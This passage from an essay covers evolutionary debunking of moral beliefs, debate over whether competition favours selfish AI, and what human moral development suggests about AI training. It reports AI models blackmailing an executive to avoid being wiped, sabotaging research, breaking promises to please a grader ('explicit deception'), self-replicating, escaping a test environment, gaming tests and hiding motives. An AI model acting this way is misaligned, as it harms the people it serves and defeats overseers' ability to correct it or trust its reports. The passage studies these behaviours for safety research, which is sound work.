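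Sterelny and Fraser can probably ignore her answer if they only want to show that words like "fair" refer to something real in human life. If they also want to show that slaveholders were mistaken, they need a further moral claim, and Street can ask where they got it. The Tlingit, for example, cooperated well with one another while keeping slaves, and we can know everything about how they cooperated without learning whether the slaves' interests should have counted equally.

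### Whether reflection can correct evolved bias

William FitzPatrick, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, thinks realists should reject the first step of Street's argument. If people believe that girls should be educated because they have seen good reasons for it, selection only had to give them the ability to reason, not the belief itself. People have used the same ability to discover quantum theory, which would have been useless in the Stone Age. FitzPatrick adds that if bees could reason, some would be philosophers, and some of those would ask whether they had any good reason to kill their brothers.

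Street doubts that such reasoning can get us any closer to the independent truth. We can only test one value judgement against others, and if evolution has distorted them all, the judgements we test with are as suspect as the ones we are testing. She also asks where an ability to recognise moral truths could have come from. Such an ability would have to be as specialised as an eye, she says, and nobody thinks an eye could develop as an accidental by-product of something else. FitzPatrick answers that we need only ordinary reasoning and the ability to think about what one ought to do. He also points out that Street's first objection assumes that evolution has influenced all our moral thinking, which he denies.

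We can correct many evolved biases by reflecting on whether they fit our other beliefs, much as you can find one slow clock in a house by comparing it with the others. The adoptive mother can correct her preference for her son because it conflicts with her belief in treating children fairly. But if every clock is ten minutes slow, comparing them won't reveal the error. The belief that suffering matters at all, if it were a mistake, would be like a fault in every clock, so a realist who wants to rule out such a mistake needs something besides reflection.

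Over the past few centuries, people in many countries have turned against slavery and come to accept that women should have equal rights. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks growing insight into moral truth explains much of this change. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, describe one way this could have happened. People who are good at learning the truth tend to gain influence, and others then learn from them. That seems right about medicine and engineering. But influential and learned people defended slavery for thousands of years, and Buchanan and Powell can explain much of the recent change by greater safety, without mentioning moral truth. Their explanation fits the history at least as well as Huemer's.

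### Whether the argument would undermine too much

Selection also shaped our eyesight and our ability to count. If its influence makes moral beliefs untrustworthy, it might seem to make all our beliefs untrustworthy, including the belief in evolution.

Street has a good answer about ordinary beliefs. An ancestor who saw two lions go into a thicket and one come out benefited from believing that one was left only because one was still there and could eat him. We can't explain why that belief was useful without assuming that it was true. Unless Sterelny and Fraser are right, we can explain why it was useful to believe that cheating is wrong without assuming that it is wrong.

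The objection is harder to answer when it concerns reasons for belief. We think that people ought to believe what the evidence supports, and this "ought" is as difficult to find in nature as the moral one. A Harvard course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out a common response to Street, that her argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief, which would be absurd. Street thinks her argument does extend to these reasons, and she is willing to accept that they depend on us too. Joyce can't accept the equivalent claim that no belief about what we ought to believe is justified, because we would then have no justification for believing his conclusion.

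Levy and Levy suggest that evolution may have given us a fairly reliable sense of evidence. Suppose an ancestor took falling temperatures as a reason to believe that winter was coming, and began to store food. Doing so helped her only because falling temperatures really are a sign of winter. If this is right, reasons for belief are safer than moral reasons, and the objection is much weaker against Street. It still causes trouble for Joyce because of how he thinks conscience evolved.

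### Whether the evolutionary story is true

Joyce thinks conscience evolved to help people resist the temptation to cheat. Levy and Levy point out that people face a similar temptation when they should be building a shelter but would rather rest. By Joyce's reasoning, selection should have given us a general sense of what we ought to do and believe, not a special sense of morality. But then his argument against moral beliefs would also apply to our beliefs about evidence, a result he has to avoid.

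They also find little sign that morality is a separate part of the mind. People in India have treated rules about food and clothing as moral, while Americans have treated similar rules as conventions. In 2011 Carolyn Parkinson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they judged harmful, dishonest and disgusting acts, and found no area active in all the moral judgements and in nothing else. This finding is weak evidence, because selection could have built a conscience out of parts that also do other jobs. But if Machery is right that some societies invented the idea of a separate moral domain, Joyce's evolutionary premise is false.

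Levy and Levy object that Street chose convenient examples. Many people believe that we should protect future generations or stop eating meat, and it is hard to see how either belief would have helped anyone's ancestors reproduce. Selection might well have favoured the belief that it is fine to kill stepchildren, yet hardly anyone holds it. Attitudes to slavery and to gay people have changed far faster than genes can. They add that the theories of kin selection and reciprocity Street relies on explain how animals behave but explain little about what they believe.

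Street could answer several of these points, because she claims only that selection shaped our basic feelings, and she allows that culture and reasoning can lead us far from them. The evidence on those feelings is mixed. Chimpanzees do return favours, as she would expect, but Ritov and colleagues found no sign that other animals mind unequal rewards. Curry and colleagues' surveys found that people all over the world approve of much the same kinds of conduct. But Levy and Levy could say that any intelligent people would find these solutions, just as they would learn to cover their heads in strong sun without needing a gene for it.

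Street says that her dilemma arises for any cause that shaped our values without regard to their truth, so she could make the same argument about culture instead of natural selection. Levy and Levy reply that culture may be better than selection at spreading true beliefs, as it has been in science. They still think that realists have to explain how people came to know moral truths. But their criticism gives us less reason to worry that biology threatens morality, because Street's and Joyce's arguments depend on biological claims that are much less certain than the theory of evolution itself.

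### Debunking one belief at a time

Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, think that sweeping debunking arguments all have the same problem, which is that the suspicious influence either isn't a main basis for the beliefs or is one but doesn't discredit them. They think narrower arguments can do better.

The psychologist Joshua Greene has offered a narrower argument about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people would flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it, though this too would kill one person to save five. Greene thinks the difference comes from an old emotional reaction against attacking someone with your own hands, and that we should give that reaction less weight.

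The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests testing this with a case in which you flip a switch and a lever knocks the man off the bridge. If people still object, the alarm can't be the whole explanation. In a similar test in 2009, Greene and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of people approved of using a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor, while about 30 per cent approved of pushing him. So physical contact affects people's judgements, though few would defend it as morally important in itself. But many people still objected when there was no contact, and they may have had a good reason, such as that it is wrong to use a person as a brake.

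The belief that outsiders matter less is a better target for an argument from evolutionary origins. We can easily explain why selection would have favoured it, and people tend to justify it with poor reasons, such as the claim that Africans descended from Cain. We rely on other beliefs when we reject this one on these grounds, so we still have something to reason from.

### What follows for choosing an AI's values

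Dale and Saad ask what debunking arguments imply for people choosing the values an AI system should act on. If all our values were hopelessly mistaken, there would be nothing sensible to choose. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, wouldn't help, because the decision to do so is itself a moral judgement. Dale and Saad think arguments against all our values are the least plausible. But a narrower argument can matter even if it is probably unsound, because it should make designers less confident. For example, if our low regard for animals comes from an evolved preference for our own group, designers should hesitate to build that low regard into a powerful AI.

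Making the AI do whatever people want may not avoid the problem. Dale and Saad point out that people may want their values corrected once they learn where the values came from. Someone also has to decide whose wishes count and how to combine them fairly, and our ideas of fairness have an evolutionary history too.

Dale and Saad also worry that an AI might meet a debunking argument after training and abandon good values as a result. Responding badly to such an argument could make a safe AI dangerous, although responding well isn't enough to make an AI safe. Hiding these arguments from a capable system probably won't work, since it could rediscover them, or notice that they were missing and wonder what its designers feared. Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much.

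They therefore propose a kind of parliament. Several AIs with different moral outlooks vote on each action, and the group acts only if a majority, or perhaps all of them, agree. In their example, the members are three copies of the language model GPT-4. One tries to produce the most well-being, one follows strict duties, and one follows common-sense morality. Researchers give them invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how they evolved. The three then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. If the vote must be unanimous, a single vote against blocks the killing.

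Suppose a bad argument has a one in ten chance of misleading each of the three members. If their mistakes are independent, it will mislead all three only one time in a thousand. But if whatever fools one also fools the others, the chance is still one in ten. Three copies of one model, told to play different parts, may well be closer to the second case. Dale and Saad suggest also using different designs and training data. This should help, though systems that have all learned from human writing might still share many weaknesses.

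Requiring agreement also blocks good actions. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving a good proposal, three members will all approve it 73 per cent of the time, and ten members only 35 per cent. Dale and Saad accept that their parliament would be a poor way to drive a car or fight a battle, where delay can be as dangerous as a mistake. They think that in most other cases a failure to act is easier to correct than a mistaken action. That depends on who is harmed by the delay. Quaker meetings also act only when their members broadly agree, and the Philadelphia meeting began to correct its mistake on slavery, by penalizing Quakers who traded in slaves, seventy years after the Germantown protest, too late for anyone who had died in slavery by then.

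## Whether selection among AI systems would favour selfish ones

Cautious AI systems will do little good if customers prefer faster, less scrupulous rivals. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition could leave people unable to choose an AI's values, and that the most successful systems would probably be selfish. The paper started a debate among biologists and philosophers that was still going on in 2026.

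### Why competition might favour selfishness

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. None of these requires genes. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new systems from old ones and imitate their rivals, and customers adopt some systems far more than others. Hendrycks concludes that selection will act on AI, and could do so very fast, since a new generation might take minutes to produce.

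In one of his examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. An agent with the second instruction may rarely commit a crime, but it has slightly more options than the first. Over time it should earn more, and other companies will copy it or lose business.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the motive. A later restatement, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build cleverer AIs that people understand less well, because people then lose some control. Biologists' definition of altruism also ignores motives. The lancet fluke, a parasite, is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, though it bears the ant it infects no ill will, because it makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing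 animal will eat them both.

Selection made people kind as well as selfish, but Hendrycks doubts that it would make AIs kind to us, because the conditions that favoured kindness among our ancestors would mostly not hold between AIs and humans. Kin selection would favour AIs that help other AIs, since humans are not their kin. Returning favours would benefit AIs only while humans had something to offer them, and people seldom cooperate with ravens for the same reason. Competition between groups wouldn't help either, because a group made up only of AIs would outperform one that included humans.

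Hendrycks also doesn't want to rely on AIs reasoning their way to morality. That would protect us only if reasoning can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs act on them. An AI that tried to create as much pleasure as possible might decide that humans take up too much space. He puts more hope in better training incentives, something like a built-in conscience, and institutions in which regulators and cooperative AIs restrain other AIs.

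Partner choice offers more hope than Hendrycks's list suggests, at least while AI systems need people to run them. Customers can drop a system that cheats them, much as foragers could leave a partner who refused to share meat. But partner choice does little for those with little to offer, so this protection would weaken as AIs came to need us less.

### The comparison with breeding dogs

Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. People have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and have often killed or refused to breed those that attacked humans. A selfish dog in such a population leaves fewer descendants.

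They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. These are the ones that matter most here:

| | Wolves | Dogs under a breeder | AI systems so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where new traits come from | Chance mutations and the mixing of genes | Much the same | Largely changes that engineers make on purpose |
| Where a new individual's traits come from | Two parents | Two parents | Many earlier systems, including rivals' |
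| What settles which ones reproduce | Survival and mating in the wild | The breeder's choice | Developers' and customers' choices |

Boudry and Friederich care most about the last row. When biologists say that natural selection produces selfish creatures, they mean selection that nobody directs. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks shows only that AI will undergo selection in the broad sense that includes breeding, but then draws a conclusion about selfishness that holds only for undirected selection.

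Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. They don't claim that domesticated means safe, since people breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They agree with Hendrycks that feral AIs, copying themselves and competing for computers and money, could be a grave danger.

### Breeders and ecosystems

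Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. It describes AI as evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its use can evolve. For this to happen, systems must multiply, pass on their traits, vary, and differ in success because of those variations. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems succeed simply by spreading. Müller and colleagues expect selfish behaviour by default in an ecosystem, and think catastrophe is less likely with a breeder.

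Their best evidence comes from experiments with self-copying programs. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave them no goal. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Some programs began to cooperate, and cheats invaded them. These programs were too simple to want anything, so Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve without a selfish motive. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen to a system that developers had already trained to be helpful.

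Müller and colleagues also think AI could evolve faster than animals do. A system could pass on what it had learned, borrow code from unrelated systems, and work out which changes would help it spread instead of relying on random mutation. Boudry and Friederich mention borrowing and foresight too, but as reasons to think AI development is less Darwinian. Both descriptions are right. Foresight makes a process less like blind selection, but it makes us safer only if it belongs to us or to something that cares about us.

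Boudry replied in the same journal in July with a short version of his essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he agrees that uncontrolled replication would be dangerous but denies that it is close. Müller and colleagues had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. This program rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that work, but Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which versions survive.

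### Who controls reproduction

When a company keeps a model on its own computers, the company decides whether the model has successors. But some developers publish their models for anyone to copy and alter, and Müller and colleagues think the result is more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced our crops and dogs, and similar variety among the people who alter AI models makes it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction.

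That is a good answer about the average system, but it takes only one careless breeder to let something out. If each of a hundred developers has a 1 per cent chance a year of releasing a system that can copy itself and spread, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so within a year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper said that no known agent could fully replicate itself and that people still had to provide what AI systems need to keep running. By July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, were citing experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instructions and had broken into other computers to do so. They say that this isn't yet evolution, but that it makes an ecosystem possible. Readers of a later essay by Boudry said that an agent running on OpenAI's models had escaped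 its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. To go feral, a system would have to escape and also produce copies that vary and keep copying themselves.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say regulators can't apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

### What buyers reward

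Hendrycks thinks competition has already led developers to trade safety for performance. Engineers could inspect the rules in Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers later turned to systems that learn for themselves, which can do far more but are much harder to understand.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made flying safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers want safe flights, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation. They admit that regulators will find it harder to list the ways AI can go wrong, because it has so many uses.

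The airline example works because a crash is public and kills the customers. But an AI that breaks the law without getting caught benefits its owner and harms somebody else. An AI that flatters its user may harm him, but he will probably like it. Hendrycks adds that a system can win customers merely by appearing useful. Müller and colleagues say that even if a company selects for docility, the platforms that use its systems may select for whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters, and adversaries may select for skill at attacking.

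Boudry compares such products to cigarettes, which tobacco companies made addictive for profit. He says the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. That is true, but he thereby concedes that a market run entirely by human choices can reward traits that buyers would reject if they understood them. Boudry can still say that those choices did not make cigarettes strive to survive. He and Friederich call a system selfish only if its own survival is one of its unconditional goals, and a market could easily produce systems that are selfish in Hendrycks's sense but not in this one.

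### Whether breeders can judge motives from behaviour

When people breed programs, they select for what they measure, which may not be what they want. *The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, describes GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolution. One test checked whether a program's output was in sorted order, and GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another test compared the output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file, after which every program got a perfect score.

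Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model this problem. In their model, a population grows fastest if its members choose an action as often as that action turns out to succeed. Suppose the best rate is 90 per cent, but the evaluator is wrongly set to reward a rate of 60 per cent. A system that searches harder will reach 60 per cent sooner, and its measured score will rise all the way. Its real loss in each generation, compared with the best behaviour, is

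0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

in logarithmic growth, or about 20 per cent. Selection by real results can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

It is harder to judge an AI's motives than to check whether it has sorted a list. Müller and colleagues say that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, and so may miss rare disasters. If a system does something terrible once in 10,000 uses, a thousand tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of catching it, but a million customers using it once each will see it about a hundred times. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that breeders will see only the surface, but says the same was true of dog breeders for thousands of years. Dogs don't know what breeders are looking for, though, and Boudry and Friederich themselves expect that a selfish AI that understood its situation would try to hide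 its motives.

They object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They add that a Darwinian account would need systems to become slightly more selfish in each generation without their designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that. The second objection is stronger than the first, because selection only ever explains why a variant spreads, not how it first arose. A little selfishness that arose by accident in training would be enough for selection to act on.

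Whether it then spread would depend on the market and the testers together. Suppose a selfish system wins 10 per cent more business than an honest one, and testers catch and scrap a share *q* of the selfish systems in each generation. Selfish systems gain ground if

1.1 × (1 − *q*) > 1

which means that testers catch fewer than about 9 per cent of them. If selfishness brings 50 per cent more business, testers have to catch a third. Now suppose there are two selfish kinds, a clumsy one that testers catch half the time and a skilful one that they catch 5 per cent of the time. With the 10 per cent advantage, the clumsy kind soon disappears, while the skilful kind becomes nine times as common, relative to honest systems, in fifty generations. Müller and colleagues make the same point about any imperfect control, which selects for whatever gets round it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

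The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* also argues that AI would be harder to control than livestock, because farmers bred animals for traits that didn't help them escape, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which does. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed us without becoming harder to control. But a chess program is good only at chess, while an agent that can write code and find weaknesses in other computers has many of the skills it would need to escape. Boudry is right, though, that having these skills doesn't mean wanting to use them.

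Boudry also says that AI systems have no drives of their own and only appear to deceive, which is hard to reconcile with experiments in which models came to pursue a reward even against their users' wishes. He argues that a model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone, yet he also says that companies retrain models that seem deceptive and select against the behaviour in later versions. If they do, which traits survive depends partly on what testers notice. Boudry takes the rising scores on tests of good behaviour as a sign that domestication is working. He may be right, but scores would also rise if models were only getting better at passing the tests.

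### If some systems went feral

Like Müller and colleagues, Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, but he thinks some will probably get out eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them deliberately. He expects the result to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and the people who fight them, with obedient AIs hunting down the feral ones. He says that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey.

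A reader of his essay added that feral dogs are still much friendlier to people than wolves are, because people bred their ancestors. Feral AIs might keep some of the docility their developers had selected for, at least at first. But in Tierra, cheats invaded populations of programs that had evolved to cooperate, so selection could gradually remove that docility.

Müller and colleagues give an example that fits Boudry's analogy less well. When cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, they made much of the Earth uninhabitable for the organisms already living there. A parasite that destroys all its hosts dies out with them, but the cyanobacteria could survive without the organisms they poisoned. For now, AI systems are more like parasites in this respect, because they can't run without the power stations and chip factories that people operate.

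## What human moral development suggests about training AI

Markets and regulators can select only among AI systems that developers have already trained, and that training may determine whether a system cares about people at all. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, contains billions of adjustable numbers that control how it responds. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly written by people. They then train it on examples of the behaviour they want. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make whatever led to high scores more likely.

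People who try to predict the results of AI training often reason from humans, because we are the only intelligent creatures known to have moral motives. But evolution and childhood both shaped us, and they resemble AI training in different ways.

| | Evolution shaping human drives | A child learning values | Training shaping an AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the selecting | Differences in how many descendants people leave | The brain's reward function, and other people's praise and blame | Success at predicting text, then graders' scores |
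| What it selects | Genes, which build the reward function and the brain's ways of learning | Habits, beliefs and desires | The numbers that determine the model's behaviour |
| What the learner starts with | The genes and drives of earlier animals | Innate drives, but hardly any concepts | Random numbers at first, but most of the concepts in human writing by the time graders are involved |

### If training resembles evolution

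In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue that developers will not get what they train for. Selection favoured ancestors who found enough energy in their food, but it produced people who love ice cream and who then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. Similarly, a company might train for helpfulness and get a system with a different goal that happened to go along with high scores. While the system was weak, it could achieve that goal only by being helpful, so nobody would notice the difference.

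Another writer imagines an AI that runs a company and whose reward depends on the share price shown on a display. At first it can raise the number only by managing the company well, so it looks like an excellent chief executive. Once it can take control of the display, it no longer needs the company to raise the number.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to become kind by luck. Our ancestors lived among relatives, and among friends and rivals who were about as strong as they were and could often detect their lies. An AI's training need not include anything like those conditions.

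The adoptive mother is a good example for their argument, because selection for reproduction produced a woman who spends her savings on a child who carries none of her genes. Most people are glad it did. But in this comparison humanity corresponds to the genes rather than to the child, so an AI might come to love something that has as little to do with us as the child does with her adoptive mother's genes.

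### Whether evolution had a goal that people failed to meet

Natural selection has no aims, but the blogger dynomight uses "evolution tried" as shorthand in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* and asks how well people still pursue the smaller goals that once led to reproduction, such as food, safety, status and parenting. dynomight scores seven such goals on a ten-point scale, with an average of 8.2. The scores are admittedly made up, but people do still care about all of these things, and some go through years of fertility treatment to have a child. They don't pursue reproduction in general, though. Very few men want to copy the Dutch sperm donor who may have a thousand biological children.

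The writer Kaj Sotala argues that natural selection never targeted fitness. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets all the palest ones breed, three-quarters of the middling ones and half of the dark ones. The gene variant for paleness then leaves more copies than its rival, so it has higher fitness, but the breeder was selecting for paleness, not fitness. Likewise, selection favoured people who cared for their children, and most people still do. Contraception is also less of a break with the past than it seems, since foragers often limited the size of their families by infanticide.

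A critic replied that old drives can lead to completely new behaviour. For nearly all of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, and then people wiped out smallpox, moved by the same curiosity, compassion and fear of death as their ancestors. Sotala answered that those ancestors would have understood and cheered.

Both may be right about people, but people living alongside an AI would have the more practical worry of whether its drives would still lead it to treat them well in circumstances its developers never tested. Human drives have had mixed results in new circumstances, since parental love led people to adopt children and the taste for sugar led to diabetes.

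### If training resembles childhood

In 2022 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argued that childhood is a much better guide than evolution. Selection acted on people's values only indirectly, through genes that built a brain which learned its values from experience. Training changes an AI's mind directly, as experience changes a child's. We can also study billions of people as they learn, whereas human beings evolved only once and nobody observed it. Pope gave about 60 per cent of the weight to evidence from human learning and 4 per cent to evidence from evolution, though he later shifted much of that weight to results from AI itself.

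Like Yudkowsky, Pope thinks people never came to want fitness for its own sake because early humans had no concept of it. None could therefore want it more than others, so selection had no variation to work on. But Pope draws a more hopeful conclusion, because developers can train a system on things it does have concepts of.

What people learn to care about in childhood also tends to last. Someone who grew up loving a dog would probably not get rid of all dogs if she became very powerful. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a family member.

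Critics answer that people are decent mainly to those about as powerful as they are. We treat most animals badly, and a man who since boyhood could destroy anyone who crossed him would probably not turn out well. Defenders of the comparison point to parents, who have almost complete power over small children, and to people who give up meat for the animals' sake. They want to find out what makes such people care, and then strengthen it. Pope notes that picking the kindest person in a thousand takes only about ten halvings of the group (2¹⁰ is 1,024), yet that person may be far kinder than average, so the causes of kindness could probably be strengthened further. That is encouraging but not strong evidence, because variation in a trait doesn't show that the trait can go far beyond the range we see. Men vary in height, for example, but the tallest in a thousand is only a head taller than average.

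The comparison is weakest in the last row of the table. Children have innate drives, and most can learn kindness because they already mind when other people are upset. An AI might have no such drives for even a perfect upbringing to act on.

### Byrnes on why people and language models behave decently

Byrnes, who thinks the brain has innate rewards for sympathy and approval, used this theory in 2025 to explain why researchers talk past one another about AI. Pessimists expect powerful systems to pursue their goals ruthlessly. Optimists reply that neither people nor language models behave like that. Byrnes agrees with the optimists' observation but thinks it has specific causes. In his view, language models behave decently because they learned to imitate people, and people do so largely because they enjoy doing what their friends would admire, even when alone. A future system trained mainly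 by reward would lack that drive unless its programmers put it in.

When someone saves up for a car, Byrnes thinks the reward starts at once, because she feels proud of her plan and imagines telling her friends about it. The usual view is that she accepts something unpleasant now for a reward in three months. A system without the drive behind this pride would save only to get the car, and pride would not keep it from stealing one if that were easier.

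Rewarding good behaviour wouldn't necessarily produce the pride either. If you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following the rules, Byrnes expects it to learn a desire to be noticed following them. It could still break them when you are out of the room. He thinks human institutions would struggle to cope with many such systems, because courts and police forces rely on the large majority of people (99 per cent, at his rough guess) who care about norms for their own sake and can keep the others in check.

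Byrnes doubts that the obvious remedy, building a drive for approval into the machine, would work. Nobody knows in enough detail how the drive works in people, and an AI doesn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people. A company might also find that its systems perform better without the drive. A clever system might get approval by fooling people or altering its own reward, whereas human frauds usually get caught eventually and can't rewrite their brains. Byrnes admits he has no proof that the idea would fail.

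His argument is most convincing for systems that learn only from reward. Language models learn from human text, but developers now train them with more and more reinforcement learning as well, so the same model can learn from both.

### Whether an AI needs to be selfish

An AI's lack of human drives might also be an advantage. Evolved animals have to look after themselves or their relatives, because a creature that cared only about an unrelated species would leave no descendants. Even loving people and loyal dogs have some interests of their own. Some writers conclude that people can make allies of other evolved creatures but can't expect complete devotion from them, whereas an AI, like a beaver's dam, could serve its makers without having any interests of its own.

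The argument shows that a selfless AI is possible. But its proponents accept that a model that learns from human writing learns to play characters who want to survive, and they think developers still have to train this out. A system with no survival instinct might also resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it is off. And if AI systems ever began to spread without anyone choosing among them, selection could favour the self-interest that their designers had left out.

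### Whether reasons teach better than examples

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested its models in a fictional company where an executive called Kyle was about to wipe the AI. The AI could read emails showing that Kyle was having an affair, and it sometimes threatened to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this behavior and a way to prevent it. They think the model treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. The model behaved worse in a similar test when the AI had a name other than Claude.

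They gave copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training and then averaged their misconduct over three tests, in which they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of one.)

| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
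| The same, with answers that discuss the ethics of the choice | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice is the most interesting case because it looks least like the test. A person had the dilemma, and the AI only talked it through with them. Yet training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit, which training on near-copies of the test did not. But the advice had to be good. In one version, Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values Claude should have. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

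In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many showed an AI handling an awkward conversation well.

This looks a lot like the difference between a parent who says "don't hit" and one who explains why. It supports Pope and Turner's comparison better than any evidence they had in 2022. Still, the "reasons" in this training were the explanations that the model gave to users, and a model can learn to give good explanations without acting for those reasons. After training on the documents, models also answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think?"

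Good behaviour doesn't always carry over to new situations, either. After training on dilemmas like those in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very unlike that training it still misbehaved much more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on near-copies of a test can make a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it.

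### Models that learn to please their grader

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. A model that cares about its score can be very hard to tell from one that cares about its users, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Batson had the same difficulty in studying kindness, and solved it by separating the two aims. In his example, Suzie drops her rich colleague once her father gives her concert tickets, which suggests she wanted the tickets rather than the colleague's company.

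Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did something similar with OpenAI's model o3. They used versions saved at four points during its reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. They trained two copies of a version, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and taught the other the reverse. Teaching these beliefs beforehand made the model less likely to treat them as part of a test.

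In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its work without the tool. This is how often each copy broke its promise:

| | Believed that the grader rewards finishing | Believed that the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Early on, the belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise. Later it multiplied them by nearly 70:

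(0.87/0.13) / (0.09/0.91) ≈ 68

In one case, the model recalled that the leaders regard any broken commitment as a failure and worked out that the grader would fail it if the tests failed. It then wrote that it would make the promise and break it, called this "explicit deception", and went ahead.

Højmark and colleagues also tested choices that have no moral significance, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leaders or the law, but their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear in some tasks and uncertain in others. The researchers had first checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader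 in three of four tests.

Training that taught models to cheat made them shift further towards the grader's preferred style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

This is close to what Byrnes predicted for his robot, but it isn't inevitable. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Nobody yet knows which difference between the two models explains the different results. The versions of o3 also had no safety training, so we can't infer from the o3 result how the finished product would have behaved.

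### Which traits spread during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one such trait, reward-seeking. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, and with enough variety it can dominate even if it starts out very rare.

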